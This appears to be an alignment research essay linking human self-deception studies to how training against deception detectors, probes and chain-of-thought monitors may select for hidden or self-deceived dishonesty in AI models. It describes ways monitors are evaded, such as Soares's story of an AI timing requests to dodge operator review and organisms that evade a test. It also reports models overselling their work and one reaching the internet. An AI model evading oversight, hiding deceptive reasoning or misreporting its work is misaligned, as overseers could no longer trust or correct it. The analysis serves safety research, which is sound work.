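In *Deception and self-deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) ran two experiments with 688 participants in total. The participants took a demanding cognitive test. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, in a short face-to-face conversation, that they had done better than other people. Before the conversation, all participants privately reported how well they thought they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others were more overconfident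 than those who did not.

They also tested whether confidence made people more persuasive. They gave participants partly random feedback on their performance, so that some became more confident than others who had done equally well. The more confident people were more persuasive in later conversations. This is better evidence than the correlation among the London students, because chance determined part of each person's confidence, so ability can't explain the whole result.

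Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, used a different design and also found that people overestimated themselves more when they expected to persuade others. The researchers paid some participants for judging their own test performance accurately and others for convincing a group that they had done well. Those who expected to persuade others also sought feedback in ways that made good news more likely. The evidence that overconfidence made them more convincing was only suggestive.

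It seems that people inflate their beliefs when they can gain from convincing others, and that the inflated beliefs can help them do so. Trivers's more specific theory is that the risk of being caught lying drives people towards self-deception. Experiments in which people are paid to persuade don't establish this, because a sincere speaker might do better even with an audience that believes nearly everything it hears.

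### Mental effort and forgetting

Jian and colleagues tried to measure how much effort self-deception saves. They divided 90 students into three groups, and 83 students completed the task. The self-deception group answered five general knowledge questions with the answers printed at the bottom of the page, then predicted their score on 15 similar questions without answers. The group got its name because people who do well with the answers in front of them often come to think that they knew the material. The deception group also had the answers for the first test, but marked its own second test after the researcher stressed that nobody would check. The control group never saw any answers.

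The method for producing self-deception has some support. Ren, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Self-Control and Social Status on Self-Deception*, used a similar method with 60 students. Those who had seen answers on the first test predicted an average of 72.83 on the second and scored 61.66. Those who hadn't seen answers predicted 60.83 and scored 61.40. The first group overestimated its score by about 11 points, while the second was off by less than one. The overestimate could be self-deception or an honest mistake about how much the answers had helped. The experiment also didn't require students to convince anyone else of anything.

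In Jian and colleagues' experiment, the students rated how demanding the task had been on four scales. The average was 62.02 in the deception group, 33.79 in the self-deception group and 28.57 in the control group. If these ratings are taken at face value, self-deception was nearly as easy as doing the task honestly, and deception was about twice as demanding as either.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, only the deception group had to mark its own answers and decide whether to cheat, which could have been more demanding whether or not anyone lied. Second, the published statistics are inconsistent. The averages and the spread within each group imply an F (the statistic that compares variation between groups with variation within them) of around 105, but the paper gives 11.29. It also reports an effect size of 0.12, when an F of 11.29 would imply about 0.22 and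 the averages and spread would imply about 0.72. The direction of the result may well be right, but the numbers aren't reliable enough to show how large the saving is.

Their second experiment comes closer to testing the role of detection. The response criticising von Hippel and Trivers's evidence also included a prediction based on their theory: if self-deception is part of an arms race with lie detection, people should deceive themselves more when they are more likely to be caught, for example when lying to someone of higher status or to several people at once. Jian and colleagues had 100 students memorise 60 Chinese words and told them to conceal half of the words later, from either a teacher or other students. They then prompted the students with the first character of each word and distinguished words the students made an effort to recall from words that came to mind without effort.

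Jian and colleagues hypothesized that students preparing to deceive a teacher would recall fewer of the words they had to conceal when they made no effort to remember, but as many as usual when they tried. A student in this state could honestly try to remember and still be less likely to blurt out a word by accident. They concluded that self-deception does work through this kind of temporary memory loss.

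Such forgetting would make a secret safer, but it is very different from a false belief about oneself. The students knew throughout that they were supposed to deceive someone, and forgetting a word for a few minutes doesn't make a person believe they never learned it. The status of the person being deceived is also an indirect measure of the risk of detection. Students might be more anxious about lying to teachers because teachers can punish them, even if teachers are no better at noticing lies.

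### Weak lie detectors

If people are bad at detecting lies, it isn't clear why natural selection would have favoured liars who deceive themselves. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of true statements.

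These figures allow a rough estimate of what sincerity is worth. Listeners believed 53% of the lies and 61% of the true statements. Suppose a self-deceived speaker sounds exactly like someone telling the truth. Believing the lie then raises the chance of success from 53% to 61%, a gain of 8 percentage points. If B is the value of being believed and C is the cost of holding the false belief, self-deception beats ordinary lying when

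0.08 × B > C

so the lie has to be worth more than about twelve times what the false belief costs. This leaves out the saved effort and the lighter punishment, both of which would lower the threshold. Even so, it suggests that self-deception would pay only for important lies or very cheap false beliefs.

Von Hippel and Trivers reply that laboratory studies underestimate how well people detect lies in ordinary life. Participants usually watch strangers tell lies that have no serious consequences, and they can't ask questions or check the story with anyone. Our ancestors lived among people who knew them well and could compare their claims with their past behaviour. This seems reasonable, and being known so well would make lying riskier. But much of the extra risk would come from people checking facts, and believing one's own lie gives little protection against that. A man who sincerely denies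 taking food is still in trouble if someone finds it in his shelter, although his neighbours may judge him less harshly if they think he forgot.

A second reply is that small advantages can have large effects over many generations. This helps the theory only if the advantage outweighs the harm done by false beliefs.

People may also be poor lie detectors because the theory is right, and the arms race produced self-deception that made deceivers hard to detect. But accurate lie detection would also have counted in favour of the theory, as evidence of strong pressure on liars. Average accuracy today is therefore weak evidence of how strong that pressure was in the past. It would be more useful to test whether listeners disbelieve knowing liars more often than sincere people who make the same false claim, in the same setting and with the same amount at stake.

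### The cost of a false belief

Self-deception can be harmful because people act on their beliefs as well as report them. A man who persuades his rivals that he is a great fighter benefits if they back down, but if he has also persuaded himself, he may start a fight he can't win. Lamba and Nityananda mention plane crashes, financial collapses and wars among the disasters that overconfidence may have contributed to.

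False beliefs about oneself may also make it harder to judge others. In the first week, the London students who overrated their own grades tended to overrate their classmates' grades too (correlation 0.30). Lamba and Nityananda suggest that self-deceived people may be easier to deceive. A simpler explanation is that these students expected generous marking and so predicted high grades for everyone. The results for ranks fit this explanation better, because the relationship was close to zero when students had to rank their classmates and couldn't place everyone highly. By the sixth week, the relationship had disappeared for grades as well.

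Supporters of Trivers's theory can point to a few ways people might limit the harm from self-deception. One is to stay close to the truth, since a mildly inflated belief is easier to defend and less dangerous to act on. Lamba and Nityananda found some evidence of this in students' predictions of their own rank, which correlated with their actual rank at 0.39. The students' predictions of their own grades, however, had almost no relationship with the grades they received. Classmates' predictions followed the same pattern, so the students' beliefs about their grades seem to have been credible even though they were almost unrelated to the actual grades. Lamba and Nityananda conclude that the danger of acting on a false belief may limit self-deception more than the difficulty of getting others to believe it.

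Another way is to keep the truth available to guide action. The fighter might believe that he is unbeatable and yet feel reluctant to fight anyone large. But observers could then learn the truth by watching him, and his rivals would soon notice that he never fights. A self-deceiver who holds the false belief only while it is useful would avoid some of this problem, provided that he recovers the truth in time.

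These trade-offs suggest that self-deception should be most common where a false belief does the believer little harm and others can't easily check it. A false belief that one is kind, or acted from good motives, meets both conditions better than a false belief that one can swim.

### Motivated reasoning without an audience

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applies similar reasoning to much of human thought in *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves* (2016). He argues that a strong desire to look good and a limited ability to lie can explain many apparent biases. He thinks that our conscious beliefs don't exist only, or even mostly, to track reality. On this view, self-deception routinely shapes even ordinary beliefs about why we do things, because those are the beliefs that other people ask us about.

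Christiano's view depends on people's limited ability to lie. If people could lie perfectly, they could keep an accurate private picture and show everyone else a flattering one, without the disadvantages of a false belief. Someone who can't lie well has to choose between looking worse and believing something false.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning algorithms might work, thinks motivated reasoning needs no such explanation. He compares it to humans' inability to fly. Nobody looks for the evolutionary advantage of not flying, because it is the default and evolution had no easy way to change it. In his account, humans and other mammals plan by searching for thoughts that seem good and moving away from thoughts that seem bad. This usually works well, but it also leads people to avoid thinking about unpleasant possibilities because not thinking about them feels better, even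 when there is no need to fool anyone.

Byrnes suggests that evolution has partly fixed this flaw. Anxiety and itches force our attention back to problems we would prefer to ignore. A fuller fix would require a different way of planning, and one that works as well may not exist.

His account explains some cases better than Trivers's does. A gambler who overestimates the chance that his next ticket will win has no one to persuade. People who have done something wrong often invent excuses when an apology would earn them more goodwill, which is odd if the bias exists to manage what others think. Part of the explanation is that people rarely get quick or clear feedback on their beliefs about complicated matters, so a comfortable belief can last for years before anything contradicts it.

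The experiments with paid persuaders are harder for Byrnes's account to explain, but they don't refute it. If money depends on convincing someone that I did well on a test, the thought that I did well becomes more attractive, and a mind that searches for attractive thoughts will be drawn to it. The reward for persuading would then direct a bias that already existed for other reasons. Both explanations can also be true. Motivated reasoning might have begun as a side effect of how brains plan, and natural selection might then have tolerated or strengthened it where it made people more convincing.

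Evidence from other animals could help distinguish the two explanations. If Byrnes is right, a mouse should avoid unpleasant conclusions much as a person does, even though mice don't have to defend their motives to each other. If the bias mainly serves persuasion, it should be much stronger in humans, and strongest on subjects where other people question us. Byrnes doubts that anyone yet knows how to tell whether a mouse is engaging in motivated reasoning.

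## How a reading of internal states comes to shape a model

In Trivers's theory, liars who gave themselves away did worse than those who didn't, and over many generations this changed what people were like. Similarly, a detector can change a model only if its score affects how the model is developed. Developers can make this happen in four ways: they can train directly against the score, subtract it from the reward, discard whatever the detector flags, or revise their methods until it flags nothing.

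### Training through the detector

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The algorithm works out how a small change to each weight would alter a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model is doing, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Developers can add the detector's reading *D* to the loss:

loss = task loss + λD

Here λ (lambda) sets how much the reading counts. The reading depends on the internal states and the internal states depend on the weights, so the algorithm can work backwards through the detector to find which changes in the internal states would lower the reading. For a logistic probe with weights *w* and score *p*, the answer is

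∂p/∂h = p(1 − p)w

so the score falls fastest when the internal states *h* move against the probe's own weights. This acts directly on the representation that the probe reads. The coding assistant could go on writing weak tests while its representation of them as being for show moved to where the probe no longer picked it up.

The pressure is also very strong. If a probe reads 500 tokens and 3,000 numbers for each, a single reply gives the training algorithm a direction in which to change each of 1.5 million numbers. Lowering the probe's reading takes only a small shift in one direction, whereas removing the dishonesty itself might require changes throughout the model. Even someone who defended training on internal states in an online post rejected this version for that reason. A participant in another discussion suggested refitting the probe at every step to follow the representation as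 it changes. That would prevent the simplest shifts, but the model might still come to represent its dishonesty in a form that this type of probe can't read.

### Subtracting the reading from the reward

Developers can instead make the reading part of the score for a whole reply:

score = task reward − λ × detector reading

The update now acts directly on what the model tends to write, instead of working backwards through the detector. The internal states change only as a result.

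The points in Cundy and Gleave's experiment fit this formula if the task reward is 2 for a lie and 1 for a truthful reply, λ is 3, and the reading is 1 for a caught lie and 0 otherwise. However, their detector affected the scores less directly than the formula suggests. Cundy explains that it sent flagged replies to an expensive labeller, who could recognise lies and preferred the truth, and left the rest to cheap raters. Under the formula alone, without the expensive labeller, a truthful reply flagged by mistake would score −2, which is worse than a caught lie.

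Suppose the detector flags a fraction *t* of lies and a fraction *f* of truthful replies, and a lie earns *a* more task reward than the truth. Truthful replies then score higher on average when

λ(t − f) > a

If *a* is 1 and the detector flags 90% of lies and 10% of truthful replies, λ has to be more than 1.25. If it flags 50% of lies and 30% of truthful replies, λ has to be more than 5. So a heavier penalty can make up for a mediocre detector on average, but a kind of lie that the detector never flags still scores 2 however large λ is.

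An accurate detector helps most early in training. Suppose a model gives 32 replies, half of them truthful and half lies, and the detector catches 15 of the 16 lies with no false alarms. Under Cundy and Gleave's scoring, the average score is about 0.09. Each truthful reply scores 0.91 above the average, and the missed lie scores 1.91 above it. The missed lie is reinforced more than any other single reply, but the truthful replies together receive 88% of the total positive reinforcement, so the model mostly learns to be truthful.

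Later in training, the lies the detector can catch may have almost disappeared. If a group contains 31 truthful replies and one missed lie, the average reward is about 1.03. The truthful replies are now slightly below average, so the update favours only the lie. Whether honesty lasts therefore depends on whether the model ever produces such a lie, and on how strongly other parts of the training, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model, keep the model from changing. Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector can end in either honesty or undetected dishonesty.

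### No direct feedback on representations

A model rewarded only for its outputs gets no direct feedback on how it represents its thoughts. Some alignment researchers think that internal readings could therefore stay informative even when the model's outputs reveal nothing. They compare the model to a person who knows that sophisticated aliens are reading her mind. She might be an excellent liar, but she wouldn't know how to hide her deceptive thoughts from them.

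Putting the reading into the reward weakens this protection, though it doesn't remove it completely. Let *P(y)* be the probability that the model writes a reply *y*, and *D(y)* the detector's reading when it does. The effect of the weights on the average reading has two parts:

∇E[D] = E[D(y) ∇log P(y)] + E[∇D(y)]

*E* means an average over the model's replies, and ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the weights. The first part comes from writing different replies, and the second from representing the same reply differently. Reward training uses only the first. At any given point in training, the same prompt and reply produce the same internal states, so the reward can favour one reply over another but not one representation of a reply over another. Training through the detector is much more dangerous because it adds the second part.

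The protection is incomplete because each update changes weights that the model uses for many purposes, so representations can drift as a side effect. Prasad and colleagues kept this drift from affecting their detector's readings by taking them from a frozen copy of the model. The reward can also favour one way of reasoning over another if the reply includes a chain of thought.

Other researchers doubt that having deceptive thoughts undetected is as hard as the alien example suggests. A person who knew about the scanner might get into the habit of acting without asking herself why, which is already close to self-deception and would leave the aliens little to read.

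### Discarding what the detector flags

Developers can also use a detector to filter training data. Suppose they have 1,000 replies, of which 200 are lies, and the detector catches 160 of the lies. If they discard those, 40 of the remaining 840 replies are lies, or about 5% instead of 20%, and all 40 are lies the detector missed. Filtering affects the model only through the data it is trained on. A single round puts modest pressure on the model, but if the model keeps writing new replies and training on those that pass, the effect comes close to that of a penalty in the reward.

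A filter can also apply to whole models. Suppose a finished model has probability *a* of being honest, *c* of being dishonest and caught, and *u* of being dishonest and missed. Developers who start afresh after each failure, and stop at the first model that passes, end up with an honest model with probability

a / (1 − c)

and a dishonest one with probability *u* / (1 − *c*). If the three probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, the final model is honest 86% of the time and dishonest 14% of the time. The chance of ending up with a dishonest model has fallen from 40% to 14%, while the chance of ending up with an undetected one has risen from 10% to 14%.

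Discarding models applies weak pressure. Developers would need an average of only 1.4 attempts, and an honest model would remain six times as likely as a dishonest one that the detector misses, because discarding only chooses among models that training would have produced anyway. Using the same detector to penalize models in the reward would be an improvement if it produced undetected dishonest models less than 14% of the time, the rate under discarding. It would be much worse if it turned most of the models that the detector would have caught into models that it misses.

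Developers rarely start from scratch. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. The company hoped to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model. The report doesn't say that internal readings influenced the decision, but it shows that a rejected model and its replacement can have a lot in common.

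Selection pressure can build up when each version of a model inherits from the one before. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* describes a cycle in which developers remove the bad behaviour their interpretability tools catch, further training creates more, and the developers again remove what they catch. After enough rounds, the surviving bad behaviour is the kind the tools miss. The post proposes that companies keep an older version that has never trained on interpretability tools, make it as widely available as the new one, and run their evaluations on it.

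### Revising the method until the detector is quiet

In the last route, developers train a model, see that the detector fires, adjust their method by changing the training data, the tasks or the reward, and try again. The detector's score doesn't need to enter any formula. Each round might take days or weeks and involve only a few alternatives, so the selection pressure is usually much weaker than in the training loop.

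A reading can also shape a model through the developers who act on it. If a probe flags the coding assistant, its developers might investigate and find that they have been rewarding tests without checking whether those tests can fail. Fixing that removes the reason for the dishonesty as well as its signs. But developers in a hurry might try twenty versions of the training method and keep the one with the lowest reading. They would then be selecting partly for honesty and partly for dishonesty that the detector misses, and they might not notice because the reading was never part of the reward.

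### The standard warning

In *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known warning against optimising a model in this way: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

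In 2025, Mowshowitz turned the warning into a rule and called training an AI with interpretability techniques "The Most Forbidden Technique". In his terms, a model produces an output X by some method M, and developers use a technique T to study M. He argued that they should train only on X, because they rely on T to detect misbehavior. If they train on T, the model learns to defeat it, and they can no longer see the model's reasoning when they most need to.

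Yudkowsky's claim is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much of each effect to expect. In the example with 32 replies, the early pressure was mostly towards honesty, and training through the detector could easily have pushed the other way. Mowshowitz's rule doesn't distinguish between these cases. There is a practical case for a blunt rule, since developers who get the balance wrong may have no way of finding out. But Mowshowitz added that the optimisation pressure available from T is precious and that developers should use it wisely, which seems to leave room for occasional decisions such as throwing out a bad model.

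### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who offered an alternative to Trivers's account of motivated reasoning, thinks the warning is right about the obvious way of doing this. But his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) argues that the human brain does something similar and partly avoids the problem. People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. The brain's reward system must therefore be responding to particular activity inside a learned model of the world, much as a probe responds to particular internal states.

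He explains this by separating beliefs from desires. We can expect something without wanting it, and want something without expecting it. Byrnes thinks that the brain stores the two in different places and updates them in different ways. In his simplified model, beliefs include thoughts and plans, and desires are a learned function that takes a thought or plan and returns a number, positive if it seems good and negative if it seems bad. If a list of numbers *b* represents the plan and another list *v* represents what the person has learned to want, the appeal of the plan is the weighted sum

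appeal = v·b

Prediction errors change the beliefs, while rewards change *v*. If a detector reads *b* and lowers the reward whenever it finds a deceptive plan, the person comes to find such plans less appealing. But in Byrnes's words, "The loop doesn't close": the penalty doesn't directly change how the person represents these plans, so the detector can still recognise them.

If the coding assistant worked like this, a penalty could make it want to write proper tests without affecting its knowledge of which tests are for show. That knowledge would stay accurate because it predicts what happens when somebody breaks the code. Language models don't have this separation, which Byrnes calls a huge difference between them and brains. Reward training changes the same weights the model uses to represent the world, so his argument is a reason to study other designs but gives little support to penalising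 a probe's reading in today's models.

Even in the brain, the protection is incomplete. Desires affect what people pay attention to and what they go on to learn, so a reward that changes desires can indirectly change beliefs. Someone who feels bad whenever she thinks about a sick friend might visit him, but she might also stop asking how he is. Byrnes accepts that such indirect effects make human social instincts less reliably kind than they seem in theory.

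Byrnes added a further correction in February 2026. Suppose the beliefs already contain two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. Nothing in how the system learns beliefs would create the second plan or push towards it, but if it arises by chance and succeeds, the reward will make the system use it more often. A plan that only partly avoids the detector might also earn some extra reward, and the system could then improve on it in steps. So separating beliefs from desires removes the pressure to distort what the detector reads, but selection can still favour plans the detector misses. Byrnes still thinks this design is much less obviously doomed than the usual one, because the reward can't directly rewrite everything the system has learned about the world.

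It isn't clear how to build such a separation into a language model. Someone in the discussion of his post suggested gradient routing, which restricts certain updates to chosen weights, so that updates based on the detector would reach only the weights responsible for desires. The person who suggested it didn't know whether such weights exist, whether developers could create them without making the model less capable, or whether the model would still end up optimised against the detector indirectly. A commenter on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* accepted that some ways of connecting internal readings to the reward make things worse, and called for a theory of which ways are safe. The commenter expected that theory to look quite different from what Goodfire is working on.

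### What developers do in 2026

Goodfire uses internal readings as a reward, while OpenAI has a long-standing rule against training on a model's chain of thought. The chain of thought is text, not an internal state in the sense used here, but the reason for the rule applies to both. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that if training rewards only results, the model has no direct incentive to hide misaligned ideas in its reasoning. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look acceptable.

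OpenAI has sometimes broken this rule by accident. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it reported that a new automated check had found several training runs in which the reward depended partly on the chain of thought. These runs affected released models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. These findings are mildly reassuring about small amounts of accidental pressure, but they provide little evidence about a detector that developers use on purpose throughout training. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would make the reasoning less reliable.

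In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines would stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so graders would score only what the model does. The guidelines would also have developers penalise models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

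OpenAI uses readings of internal states during training as an alarm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that covers all of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Probes check the internal states for suspicious patterns, other models review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the whole transcript before the system alerts a person. In September, when one model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

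A probe used in this way shapes the model only through the people who respond to its alarms. Its influence could grow if companies used alarms to decide which runs continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. The company also evaluates how easily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment.

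Developers may soon have to rely more on readings of internal states. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write in a chain of thought. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase control over the chain of thought. Both measures are imperfect, but the paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. In his September essay, Pachocki had already suggested combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have access to internal states.

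Even if developers keep both kinds of reading out of the reward, the model may not reason honestly. Pachocki warns that a model whose thoughts generally seem aligned can learn motivated reasoning if developers train it hard enough on very difficult goals. It then adjusts its thoughts as needed to reach the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

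## Why the pressure might favour a false self-model

The argument that inspecting a model's internal states selects for self-deception can be reconstructed as five premises:

1. Misleading the people who oversee a model earns task reward.
2. The detector's reading affects training.
3. The detector responds to a represented intention to mislead, or to a mismatch between what the model believes and what it reports, and not to the driving computation.
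4. A system can keep the rewarded behaviour without showing that sign.
5. Training can reach a self-deceived system about as easily as an honest one or one that conceals its deception.

If all five are true, a model with a false self-model keeps the reward and avoids the penalty. The first four have some support from experiments or worked examples. The fifth has the least support, but the conclusion depends on it as much as on the others.

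### Whether misleading people pays

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* (2026) describes current frontier models as overselling their work, claiming to have finished before they have, and exploiting flaws in their tasks in ways that users would reasonably call dishonest. We would expect this if graders sometimes reward work for looking good. This behaviour doesn't show how large the reward for misleading people is. Cundy and Gleave built that reward into their scoring instead of measuring it.

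The main objection is that developers can remove the reward for deception. If they deliberately add bugs to the coding assistant's code and give credit only for tests that catch them, weak tests earn nothing and the assistant gains nothing by misdescribing them. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this as one of two ways to solve the problem. Developers would ensure that, however hard an AI thought about whether to deceive its operators, the correct answer would always be no.

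Soares doubts that this is easy. He thinks an AI deceives people because deception really would help it reach its goals and developers have built something that is good at finding what helps, not because it has a trait of deceptiveness. A grader can check whether a test catches a bug, but will struggle to check whether a long research report left out an inconvenient result. The first premise is therefore true of only some tasks, and is most likely to be true where people rely on the model's own account because they can't check the work.

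### Whether the reading reaches training

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* raises a practical objection to the second premise. Companies have highly optimised systems for training frontier models, and the post argues that they won't soon add internal readings to them without a large benefit, because doing so would be awkward. Many safety researchers also want to keep interpretability as a held-out test, one that isn't used in training. If developers respect that, only the weaker routes remain, such as discarding models that fail an audit.

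People who discussed the post disagreed about how awkward it would be to add a probe's score to the reward. One estimated that it would take them a few days at most. Another commenter said that companies have long used reward models, which are basically probes because they score replies by applying a simple linear function to a language model's final internal states. That comparison is less worrying than it sounds, because a reward model normally uses its own internal states as it processes the reply, not those of the model in training.

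A third participant worried about companies' incentives. If a technique based on internal readings appeared to stop models from exploiting flaws in their tasks, companies might adopt it without a separate detector to check whether the behaviour had stopped or only become harder to see. Developers have more control over the second premise than over any of the others, but commercial pressure could make it true before anyone decides that it should be.

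### What lie detectors look for

The usual definitions of lying support the third premise. Like Hopkins and colleagues, Anthropic researchers count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, so a sincere falsehood isn't a lie. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the question is similarly whether a statement is a lie for the model in question.

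The same assumption can enter the data that researchers use to build or test detectors. In one project on deception, Anthropic researchers asked a model a question in a neutral setting and recorded its answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure and treated a conflicting answer as possible deception. GPT-5 reviewed these candidates with access to all the facts, and its review changed about 25% of the labels.

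A self-deceived coding assistant would give the same answer both times, so nobody would review it. A detector trained on such labels would learn from examples in which self-deception counts as honesty.

But detectors don't always measure what their designers intended. When Cundy and Gleave examined theirs by hand on a single example, its score depended heavily on whether the reply was true, even for replies unlike those it had trained on. It also relied partly on superficial patterns, which they could exploit with a sensible reply. A detector that responds to falsehood in general might catch a sincere false claim if the model represents the relevant facts somewhere. For example, the assistant could represent itself as a thorough tester and also represent, when it reads one of its tests, that the test can't fail. Whether the detector fires may depend on whether claiming to be thorough activates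 that knowledge.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* asks whether detectors can measure beliefs and intentions at all. We describe people and models as believing or intending things, but a network computes numbers, and no single variable in it has to correspond to "intends to mislead". A commenter on the post replied that interpretability tools can already catch some cases in which a model believes one thing and says another. The commenter cited a paper which found that models evaluate a statement's truth separately from deciding whether to lie about it, but accepted that this approach might not work for every kind of deception.

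Nobody can yet settle this by experiment. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that it is hard to test whether a detector would catch strategic deception without examples of it that researchers are reasonably confident in. Confirmed examples of self-deception would be even harder to find, because the usual procedures would label them honest. The third premise describes the detectors researchers try to build, and may not be true of every detector they end up with.

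### Deception without a deceptive thought

Alignment researchers sometimes illustrate the fourth premise with a story about simulated evolution. Around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Organisms eventually evolved that recognised the test environment and stopped reproducing until they left it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, the organisms began to speed up at random, so some still passed. The organisms had no thoughts, so they evolved to evade his test without any deceptive thoughts that a search could have found.

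Soares applies the idea to a system that does think, an imagined AI that designs experiments for a biology lab staffed by people. Its developers have trained it against deceptive thoughts so thoroughly that it can't think about how to get around its operators. It notices that long lists of instructions lead to long delays. This happens because the operators review long lists before acting on them, but the AI can't consider that explanation, because thinking about review is too close to thinking about deception.

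The AI therefore treats the delays as an ordinary obstacle. When its reasoning about them keeps breaking off, it tries a method that has worked on other problems, which is to represent the situation as an abstract network. The operators become points, and numbers on the links stand for how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. The AI searches the network and finds that it can solve the problem by sending about a dozen small requests first and saving the long one for a particular weekday. It would avoid review without having any thought that its training had taught it to block.

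Developers can't easily train this away, because each step is useful elsewhere. An AI that couldn't translate a problem into another form would also be worse at strategy games and at routing traffic through a network. Soares calls his story fanciful and doesn't expect real systems to think this way. He argues that general skills can combine to deceive people even if no single skill is deceptive.

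The argument about deep deception explains why selection would favour such combinations. A model can try one approach after another and keep whatever earns reward without a penalty, so trial and error produces what would otherwise have required a deceptive planner.

One objection is that developers could make an AI dislike deceiving people and equally dislike looking for ways to get the benefits of deception without technically deceiving anyone. It might also examine each plan from several angles before acting. Such an AI could still stumble on a plan like the one in Soares's story, but it wouldn't be searching for one. Another objection is that deception has an effect on people, who end up deceived, so an AI could predict that effect and avoid it like any other bad outcome.

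Both objections seem right about an AI that cares whether people end up with false beliefs, but the fourth premise is about an AI that has only learned to avoid the sign a detector looks for. The objections therefore limit where the premise applies. They also suggest that training should target whether people are misled, as well as whether the model thinks about misleading them.

These stories are only partial examples of self-deception. Ofria's organisms had no self-model. The AI in Soares's story has an incomplete picture of the operators, but it doesn't misrepresent its own aims. Reward also can't have preserved this gap for helping the AI avoid review, because the exact situation never came up in its training. The stories show that deception can survive without its usual internal signs, but not that a false self-model would replace them.

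### A model with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows what would follow if training could reach every type of system. It compares four versions of the coding assistant. The honest one tests properly or admits that it hasn't. The open deceiver knowingly lies in a way that the detector usually catches, while the concealed deceiver knowingly lies but mostly avoids detection. The self-deceived version sincerely believes that it tests thoroughly. Each version's score is its task reward minus λ times the detector's reading, with λ set at 0.5.

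| Type | Task reward | Detector reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Open deceiver | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Concealed deceiver | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Self-deceived | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

The open deceiver earns the most task reward because nothing limits its lying. The concealed deceiver earns a little less because it has to stay hidden. The self-deceived version earns slightly less still, since its false belief about itself will sometimes cause mistakes, but the detector can't distinguish it from the honest one.

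Suppose 90% of a population is honest at the start, 9.89% are open deceivers, 0.1% are concealed deceivers and 0.01% are self-deceived. Each round multiplies every type's share by e raised to the power of that type's score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Round | Honest | Open deceiver | Concealed deceiver | Self-deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.89% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 12 | 96.5% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
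| 32 | 47.7% | 0.1% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 24.9% |
| 115 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 84.5% |

For the first dozen rounds the detector seems to work, because open deceivers disappear and the honest share rises. The concealed type overtakes the honest one after about 32 rounds, and the self-deceived type overtakes the concealed one after about 115. Developers who watched only the detector wouldn't notice these changes, because its average reading is about 0.038 in round 12, when nearly all the assistants are honest, and about 0.032 in round 200, when almost none are.

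The time that one type takes to overtake another is

rounds = ln(ratio of starting shares) / (difference in scores)

This is ln(900) / 0.21, or about 32, for the concealed and honest types, and ln(10) / 0.02, or about 115, for the self-deceived and concealed types.

Raising the penalty weight λ puts honesty ahead of open deception once λ is above 0.34, and ahead of concealed deception once λ is above 3.125, but it can never put honesty ahead of self-deception. The detector gives the honest and self-deceived types the same reading, so both receive the same penalty and the self-deceived type keeps its lead of 0.23. Likewise, a heavier penalty can't change the gap between any other two types that a detector reads alike.

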